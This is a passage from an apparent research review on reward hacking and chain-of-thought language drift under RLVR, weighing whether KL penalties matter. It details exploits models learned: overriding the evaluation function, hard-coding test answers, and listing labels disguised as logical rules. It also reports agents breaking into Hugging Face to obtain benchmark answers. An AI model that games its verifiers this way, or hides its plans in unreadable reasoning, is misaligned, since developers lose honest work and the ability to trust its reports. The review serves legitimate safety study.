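The measure is the bigger problem. It divides the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula then divides by a constant of about 0.0000001, which turns a later accuracy of 36% into 3 million. Such a run would show little "damage" however much the model hacked the reward, because almost none of the differences would be positive.

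The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the data either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β reduces the variety of the model's outputs, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But entropy was nearly the same in all three models after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in their appendix shows that entropy rises with β. With only three conditions, damage would rise with each increase in β one time in six by chance.

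## Drift in written reasoning: what training on answers alone does to language

When a verifier checks only the final answer, the words before it affect the reward only by making a correct answer more or less likely. A policy could therefore keep earning reward while its written reasoning became harder for people to follow. The discovery hypothesis similarly assumes that a policy moves far from human text once the KL penalty is removed. Studies of language give some idea of how far policies actually move.

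### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat human language as a fixed but unknown distribution over reasoning and answers, $P_{\text{human}}$. They define a policy's *language drift* as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This reverses the order of the usual KL penalty, so it grows large when the policy hardly ever writes something that people do write.

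Language drift is an odd measure of readability. A policy that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while a policy that writes perfect English but never uses a particular common phrase has infinite drift.

### What the reward permits

Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR permits unlimited language drift. They model a training run as any sequence of policies whose average reward never falls. They then mix the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the most likely correct answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift grows without limit.

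So a reward for correct answers doesn't rule out drift. But the proof gives no reason to expect that gradient training would take this path, and Sullivan and Koller state that RLVR makes drift possible but does not itself cause it.

An ordinary KL penalty wouldn't rule out unlimited drift in this sense either. Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time and gives one particular wrong response 1% of the time. If training nearly eliminates that response, accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.001 to the reward. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats, so even at β = 0.04 the penalty is only 0.0004 and the objective improves. Language drift, however, goes to infinity as the probability of the response approaches zero, because people sometimes write it. The theorem therefore doesn't show a difference between training without a penalty and training with a typical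 one.

Sullivan and Koller prove that drift during supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. They assume that the training distribution gives every possible response some probability, so the training loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to any one of them.

The limit may be far too high to matter, though. It depends on how many times more probable a response can be in people's writing than in the training data. If each word of a 100-word response were twice as probable in people's writing, that ratio would already be about $10^{30}$. Sullivan and Koller accept that a supervised run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

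### What it costs to limit drift

Their most worrying theorem is that for any cap on language drift, some policy that exceeds the cap gets more reward than every policy within it. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance.

A policy with the highest possible reward has infinite drift, even if its reasoning is in plain English, because it never gives a wrong answer and people sometimes do. Sullivan and Koller leave open how much reward a policy would lose under a given cap on drift.

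A simple case suggests that the cost could be small. Take one prompt with a single correct answer. This is the least drift, in nats, with which a policy can reach a given accuracy:

| How often people answer correctly | 90% accuracy | 99% accuracy | 99.9999% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.61 | 6.21 |
| 1% | 2.22 | 4.50 | 13.6 |
| Practically never | 2.30 | 4.61 | 13.8 |

A cap of 5 nats would therefore reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point, however hard people find the problem. The policy that achieves this produces the same text people write when they get the answer right, but much more often. This does not show whether training could find such a policy.

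Sullivan and Koller argue that if a policy uses human-like reasoning to correctly answer problems people can't solve, it must be using the words in a new sense. But the policy could also write a correct argument that few people would have thought of and many could follow. Their measure, like the KL penalty, depends on how rarely people write something rather than whether people can follow it.

Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem by experiment. They cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward as support, but that reward had little effect on scores. Other studies of mixed languages disagree about the cost:

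- Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, found that a multilingual model's reasoning drifts back to its main pretraining language even when the prompt is in another one, and that correcting this involves a trade-off with performance.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a study of a small model in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and an added language reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

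In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, the policy drifts toward the kind of text most common in the base model's training data, so a policy can switch out of the prompt's language without becoming less like its base model.

There is also some evidence that training can keep reasoning closer to the starting model with little loss in performance. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write each solution together with a frozen copy of the starting model. A coin flip at every word boundary decided which model wrote next. The verifier scored the joint solution, and only the trained model's tokens affected its updates. Working alone, the resulting model did about as well on competition mathematics as one trained with ordinary GRPO.

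Its solutions were also easier for the original model to continue. When the two models took turns at each reasoning step, together they scored 99.8% of what the trained model scored alone, compared with 94.3% after ordinary GRPO. Jiao and colleagues also tried explicitly regularizing GRPO toward the original model, which is close to what a KL penalty does, but this gave a worse combination of accuracy and compatibility.

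### Three small models on grade-school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each model they searched for good settings, then ran both methods with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

To measure readability, they cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models then guessed the final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

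The last three columns of the table give the area under the curve of the difference between the two methods. Negative numbers mean the reasoning was less readable after RLVR.

| Base model | Accuracy before | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLVR | Readability | Readability at similar accuracy | Readability to models from other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
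| Gemma | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma became less readable with RLVR than with supervised fine-tuning, while Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. The base models kept writing new questions after answering the one in the prompt, and the verifier checked only the last answer. When the base Qwen model gave more than one answer, its first was right 41% of the time, so it could gain most of its reward by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had to learn something new.

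In the last column, Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR from other seeds were worse at following the reasoning than their supervised counterparts were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If this also happens in large models, a developer can't assume that a second model trained on the same problems will be able to follow the first one's reasoning.

The hypothesis that new tasks cause drift is plausible, but it rests on one model, Qwen, that differed from Llama and Gemma. Qwen also had a different pretraining history and far higher accuracy. Llama and Gemma got most problems wrong even after training, and muddled reasoning toward a wrong answer is presumably hard to follow in any style.

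The test may also exaggerate the drift. GSM8K's example solutions are short and calculate something in almost every line. In the samples that Sullivan and Koller publish, Llama after RLVR often restates the facts of the problem first, so a solution cut off halfway has done less of the arithmetic. The answer is then harder to guess, even though the text is no harder to read. Some samples do contain odd language. In a problem about a $100 dog grooming with a 30% discount, the model wrote that the dog cost $100, then correctly gave the price of the grooming as $70, which a person would still follow easily.

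Sullivan and Koller compared the RLVR models with models that had just been fine-tuned to imitate written solutions. They didn't measure the readability of the base models, so the gap could mean that RLVR made the reasoning less readable, that supervised fine-tuning made it more readable, or both.

The experiment also can't show what a KL penalty would have done, because Sullivan and Koller didn't vary it. They used DAPO, whose standard recipe has no penalty, and they list their clip limits but no KL coefficient, so β was presumably 0 in every run.

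### Staying close without a penalty

The best-known evidence that policies drift fairly little comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld and colleagues trained with β = 0. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of three tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Some were trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and others with supervised fine-tuning. All were then tested on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

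Forgetting depended closely on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A simple function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment run to convergence, and 71% in the language models.

The image experiment also tested the explanation. The network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any answer digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies were equally good. Reinforcement learning found one close to the starting network. The researchers then calculated which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting evidently depended on how far the network moved, rather than on the training method as such.

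A comparison of four training methods on the chemistry questions suggested that training on the model's own samples kept it closer to the starting model, whether or not the method also learned from failures. A policy that trains on its own samples mostly reinforces text it was already likely to write.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

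*Retaining by Doing* compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). Both gave about the same balance between learning the new task and forgetting old ones, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. The paper also found that KL divergence doesn't always predict forgetting, so the relationship between the two reported in *RL's Razor* may not be general.

These results conflict with Sullivan and Koller's less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance from the starting model, whereas Sullivan and Koller tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. Reinforcement learning could leave a weak base model close to its starting point and still hard to follow, while supervised fine-tuning could move it further, toward clearer solutions. The supervised data also differed. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues used solutions written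 by DeepSeek-R1, whose style is probably quite different from that of a 3-billion-parameter chat model.

The runs in *RL's Razor* also made only a single pass through the data, so they are weak evidence about runs of thousands of steps. Sullivan and Koller cite ProRL's long runs as evidence that RLVR can teach a model new behavior. *RL's Razor* proves that training converges to the closest fully successful policy, but the proof assumes a simpler family of policies than neural networks.

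### Which tokens change

A longer run without a penalty still leaves most of a model's token predictions nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the predictions of a DAPO-trained Qwen2.5-32B with those of its base model at every token of the trained model's own solutions to AIME problems. The two distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions. The figure was over 98% for a SimpleRL version of the same base model, which was trained with a KL penalty.

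The penalty may explain some of that difference, but the two recipes also differed in other ways. In a more controlled comparison, Meng and colleagues trained a smaller model with DAPO at two upper clip limits, and lowering the limit was enough to make the changes sparser. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than DAPO did.

Even where the distributions differed substantially, DAPO mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. At more than 80% of these positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three. That token had a probability below 1% in the base model at only about 5% of these positions.

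Small changes can add up, so this may be weaker evidence against the discovery hypothesis than it looks. Three consecutive choices with a probability of 1% each produce a one-in-a-million behavior, and a long response has room for many such choices. A few tokens can also have a large effect. When Meng and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in the DAPO model's solutions with the base model's choices, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 45% to roughly the base model's 8%.

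Jiao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the total distance. After ordinary GRPO, the original model's average loss in predicting the trained model's reasoning was 0.129 nats per token. The KL divergence can't exceed that loss, so the text was still very predictable. Yet over 1,000 tokens the limit comes to 129 nats, far more than the 14 nats needed to turn a one-in-a-million exploit into a certainty. (Jiao and colleagues describe their KL term as the same as GRPO's, so this run may have had a penalty.)

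### Unreadable reasoning in released models

Some released models write strange things. A reader's comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a forum post about chains of thought, quotes OpenAI's o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private language, since it repeats words, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for sounding human. Jiao and colleagues mention a more purposeful case, where GPT-6 Astra used its own algebraic shorthand to plan moves in puzzle games.

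A model that reasons well doesn't necessarily write chains of thought that weaker models can use, according to several evaluations that Jiao and colleagues cite, including *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) is often cited as systematic evidence of this drift. According to Sullivan and Koller, it found nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them considerably lowered performance. If so, the model got some use out of text that people couldn't read.

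The results for DeepSeek-R1 now look unreliable. In *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model. The test used 100 hard science questions with three responses to each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was:

| Hosting company | Average illegibility | Responses graded 7 or higher | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
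| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 20% | 37% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.3 | 0% | 41% |

On the questions where the original reasoning was least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. The gibberish probably came from a faulty installation of the model rather than its training. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper didn't properly support some of its claims, but still found it interesting that models seemed to make some use of illegible text. Jose also thought, though not confidently, that the results for Qwen models were less likely to depend on the hosting company.

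DeepSeek-R1 is a poor test of removing the KL penalty because its training included a weak one, along with readable examples and a language reward. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o3 and GPT-6 Astra were trained with a KL penalty.

### Strange language and exploits

None of these studies measured a hack rate. Sullivan and Koller deliberately exclude odd language that a policy learns because it fools a reward model, and focus on new but coherent ways of writing. This drift earns no reward by itself, whereas an exploit becomes more common because the verifier rewards it. A policy's language can therefore drift without the policy learning to exploit the verifier, and the reverse is also possible.

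The dog-grooming solution reached a correct answer through oddly worded reasoning. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs, by contrast, models trained with the KL penalty wrote ordinary-looking reasoning and then submitted exploits. A developer who took readable reasoning as a sign of honest work would have wrongly trusted those models.

Whether or not language drift helps a policy find exploits, it can make them harder to catch. If the policy plans an exploit in a shorthand that neither people nor other models can follow, reading its reasoning won't reveal the plan, which is a reason to keep the reasoning readable.

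The evidence favors a modest version of the hypothesis about discovery. Without a penalty, policies mostly reuse choices that were already likely under the base model, so common exploits are easy to reach and very rare ones are hard. But a few unusual choices can combine into a very rare exploit, so these averages can't show where a particular exploit came from.

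## Exploits in coding models: inherited from pretraining or newly found

The most direct way to find out whether an exploit predates reinforcement learning is to sample the starting model and count how often the exploit appears. The few teams that have done this for coding models found little that needs to be explained by drift from the starting model. Some exploits were already common, and one that looked new appeared in about one in 1,100 of the starting model's responses. The best candidate for an exploit first found during training comes from an experiment that didn't report a starting rate.

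### Sorting exploits by familiarity

Drift matters most for exploits that the base model would almost never write, so it helps to sort exploits by how familiar they are.

Some exploits are common in human text. Programmers often write functions that work on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones, and many of these functions pass a short test suite. The failures are honest mistakes, and a model that imitates people will make them too. The KL penalty discourages moving away from the base model, so it does nothing to remove these mistakes.

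Programmers know of other exploits, such as hard-coding the expected answers, replacing a test with one that always passes, or stopping a program before its tests run. They sometimes leave something similar in unfinished code but seldom submit it as a solution. A base model has probably learned how to do these things and will rarely do them unprompted.

Other exploits appear to be new, perhaps because they depend on a peculiarity of one training environment. A policy might need to drift before it could find them. But an exploit can also look new because nobody has drawn enough samples. If 1,000 samples contain no exploit, its true rate could still be 0.3%, and a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would then produce it about 16,000 times without any drift.

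### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the most familiar kind of exploit. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per task, and a later project, MBPP+, added about a hundred more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the tasks. Half the runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests and the other half for passing the new ones. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. The KL coefficient was 0 throughout. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

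Many programs passed the original tests but failed the new ones, but training didn't make such programs more common. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. On held-out problems, the models trained on the weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points.

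The starting model largely determined which tasks gave undeserved reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from this model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated the share that failed the new ones. This share predicted how much of each task's reward later went to programs that passed only the original tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Zhang also compared the errors before and after training. Zhang had the untrained models write new programs for 11 persistent sources of undeserved reward and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. In 9 of the 11 cases (7 or 10 under other ways of counting), the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training. Without this filtering, the wrong outputs were less common before training than after. This pattern matches the small exact model's prediction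 for when training raises the probability of all accepted responses and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

This is good evidence of inheritance, though the comparison with untrained models was exploratory and not one of the registered tests. The untrained models had also been through instruction tuning, so some of the errors may have come from that stage instead of pretraining.

It is also hard to tell which programs are really wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that the "true" signal in such a study is itself a test suite or a human judgment. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the new tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the new tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Under an earlier version of the audit rules, the figure was 69%.

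The result also may not hold for longer runs or larger models. Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models, then trained those two for 800 steps with fresh seeds. The share of undeserved reward still didn't grow, although the test on one model would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

The experiment shows that a policy can train against leaky tests at β = 0 for hundreds of steps without learning to exploit them more. It had no penalized run for comparison, so we can't tell from it what a KL penalty would have changed.

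### Overriding the evaluation function

Use of a different exploit grew quickly even though training included a penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution. If the response defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real one. The prompt doesn't mention this flaw, and nobody fine-tuned the model to use it.

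In the first version of the experiment, before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of responses. Hacking rose sharply after about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. By the end of training, 79% of responses to test problems were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem but also overrode the evaluation function.

Each step sampled 256 responses, so even if the policy had never drifted from its starting point, the first 80 steps would have contained about 18 uses of the exploit or attempts at it.

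The exploit's late takeoff doesn't show that the model discovered it during reinforcement learning. If training reinforced a rare exploit that was there from the start, it would also appear to take off late, because steady growth from a low rate looks sudden on a graph. For example, if the exploit starts at 0.09% of responses and its odds rise by 10% at every step, it stays below 10% of responses for the first 50 steps and passes 50% at step 74.

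Wong and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the later version. Raising the exploit rate from 0.09% to 79% adds about 5.0 nats of KL divergence if nothing else changes, so the penalty would be 0.005, compared with a reward of 3 for passing the tests. On the standard problems, all ten unmonitored runs learned to hack.

Problem difficulty affected hacking more than a penalty of this size could. With the same coefficient but easier problems, the policy learned to hack in only 60% of runs, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues suggest that more frequent correct answers gave training something other than hacks to reinforce.

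The exploit belongs with the known but rarely used ones. Some replacement functions were empty, some printed results without checking them, and others checked only the examples in the problem. All of these resemble placeholder or careless test code that people write. Some may have begun as honest attempts to supply a function that the prompt mentioned but didn't show. When the prompt explained that the evaluation function raises an error if a test fails, a single run ended with a hack rate of only about 21%. The reward doesn't depend on why the policy wrote the function, so training can reinforce an innocent habit in the same way as a deliberate trick.

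### A higher starting rate doesn't always mean earlier hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the model with more exploits at the start doesn't always hack sooner, though it might be expected to if training only amplified what was already there. They collected 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3, most of them with the same flaw in the evaluation function. They measured the starting rates with 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which half of the responses were exploits.

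One model with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach that point than another with a lower rate. The onset depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and it also varied between runs of the same recipe. More responses per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Putting easy problems first could also make it start earlier, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped later in training, when there were few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

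A second flaw in the same study gives clearer evidence that training can change the model's initial mix of responses. The model was prompted to write minimal code that passed the examples shown, and the verifier gave full reward to any program that did. Among the programs that passed only those examples, ordinary attempts with mistakes were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. If training had left the relative odds of accepted responses unchanged, hard-coding would have stayed rarer.

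Both results are possible if an exploit can spread from one problem to another. Li and colleagues contrast studies in which the policy inherits its exploits with studies in which training amplifies them. They propose that the difference depends on how widely each exploit works, as it did in their multiplication model. Zhang's wrong programs each exploit a gap in the tests for one task, whereas overriding the evaluation function works on every problem. Hard-coding the examples is also a general trick, though the text differs for each problem.

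This explanation fits the cases well, but it is still a hypothesis. The studies also differed in their models, problems and learning rates, and nobody has varied how widely an exploit works in a full-sized coding model while keeping everything else the same.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

The strongest evidence for a newly learned exploit comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), the model receives facts about some trains, such as the colors of their cars, and is told which trains go east. It has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier checks only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a list naming each eastbound train also passes.

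Helff and colleagues detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the answer again, since only a real rule still works with the new names.

Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, taken from the stage just before RLVR, trained for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with renamed trains. For the copy trained on the original check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. The copy trained on the renamed version scored almost the same on both, so fixing the verifier removed the incentive to list labels.

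Moya and colleagues cite this work as a case of reinforcement learning eliciting a new behavior. They may be right, but Helff and colleagues don't report how often the starting model listed labels. The rate was probably low, since the two scores began close together, though the curves would barely show an exploit used in 1% of responses. The onset at step 250 is also weak evidence that the exploit was absent before then, as the growth example above shows. Listing answers instead of computing them is the same exploit as the lookup table, written in formal logic.

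Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 tasks each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never listed labels, while GPT-5 nano did so on 368 tasks and GPT-5 on 4. Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR list labels. Not all such models do, however, since the released 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 were trained with RLVR and never did. The training methods of the GPT models are also presumed rather than known.

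GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, using a long series of alternatives that each named one car. This disguised list comes closer than the other exploits to something a person would almost never write. It is unknown how often GPT-5's base model produces such lists, or what KL coefficient was used in GPT-5's training.

The four training studies compare as follows:

| Study | Exploit | Starting rate measured? | KL coefficient | What happened in training |
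|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Wrong programs that pass weak tests | Yes | 0 | Share of rewarded responses stayed flat |
| Wong and colleagues | Overriding the evaluation function | Yes, close to zero | 0.001 | All ten runs on the standard problems learned to hack |
| Deng, Bie and Ponomareva | The same, and hard-coding the examples | Yes | 0.001; 0.01 in some runs | Onset varied widely between recipes |
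| Helff and colleagues | Listing labels | No | Not stated; probably 0 | Exploit appeared around step 250 |

Helff and colleagues followed the default Olmo 3 recipe, which omits the KL penalty according to the Olmo 3 report, so their runs probably had no penalty. Exploitation grew in their runs and in Wong and colleagues' runs, which had a weak penalty, but not in Zhang's runs, which had none. The exploits were very different, so we can't determine the penalty's effect by comparing these cases, but the KL coefficient alone is evidently a poor predictor of whether an exploit will grow.

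### When earlier training supplied the exploit

Some of the best-known evidence on hacking in coding models can't show where exploits come from, because the researchers supplied them. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model knowledge of the exploits. The model then learned to use them during reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The study's main finding is that this hacking generalized into broader misalignment.

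Since the model already knew the exploits, the study would not test whether it could discover them at any KL coefficient. The UK AI Security Institute's open version had the same limitation. However, Anthropic knew of the flaws from real training, so an earlier model had presumably found them without being taught them. That makes discovery in production plausible, but it doesn't show how rare the exploits were in the earlier model's base model.

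Exploits can also pass from one model to another by accident. In the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a few of another model's exploits in the fine-tuning data were enough to seed hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar loop at OpenAI, where a reward model gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and creatures like them. Trained models learned to mention them, and their outputs went into the fine-tuning data for new models, which also came to mention them excessively.

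A fine-tuned starting model can learn exploits from another model's outputs in its fine-tuning data, as well as from human text. A KL penalty toward that starting model will then help preserve those exploits.

### Why the timing says little about the penalty

Reports of reward hacking became more common at about the same time as recipes without a KL penalty. *DAPO*, one such recipe, appeared in March 2025. Three months later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which described increasingly clear cases in models from several developers. The models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores.

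The models could recognize that users didn't want them to cheat, and they disavowed cheating when asked. That suggests the exploits were familiar kinds of cheating, like those found in human text. Asking for honest work didn't reliably reduce cheating. In one test that MIRI reports, the hack rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

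It's unclear whether a missing KL penalty contributed to the hacking in these reports. The developers of the closed models haven't said whether they used one, and several other things were changing that could increase hacking by themselves.

Training runs became longer, and models began to reason for longer when answering. In Helff and colleagues' tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never listed labels, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training setup but more RLVR, did so on 13 of the 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini listed labels on no tasks at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest. The released model is the same at every setting, so the hack rate can rise substantially without any change in training.

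Tools made new exploits possible. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training coding agents, describes agents that obtained the reference code instead of solving the problem, in one case through the project's version history. A model that can only write a function can't do this, however far it drifts from its starting point. Wong and colleagues mention a more serious incident, in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents needed network access to attempt the break-in. Some people have suggested reward hacking as an explanation.

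Exploits also depend on the tests. Zhang cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training coding models, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. As developers move from short functions to repairs of whole software projects, the tests have more behavior to cover, and models produce fewer correct answers to compete with exploits because the tasks are harder. Evaluators have also been looking harder for hacking, which would raise the number of reports even if the rate of hacking stayed the same.

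The missing penalty may still have contributed indirectly. Skywork dropped its penalty because it held back later stages of training, so removing it could have made long runs more productive and given rare exploits more time to become common. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero and NVIDIA's model had long runs with a weak penalty and reference resets, so removing the penalty isn't necessary for long training.

A better test would start from an exploit with a known low rate and vary only β, keeping the model, tools, problems and training length fixed. The runs by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva come close. They use β values of 0.001 and 0.01 with the same flaw and measured starting rates, but the paper doesn't report separate results for the two values. Adding runs at 0 and at a much higher value, such as 0.3, would show whether the penalty slows a rare exploit, prevents it or makes no difference.
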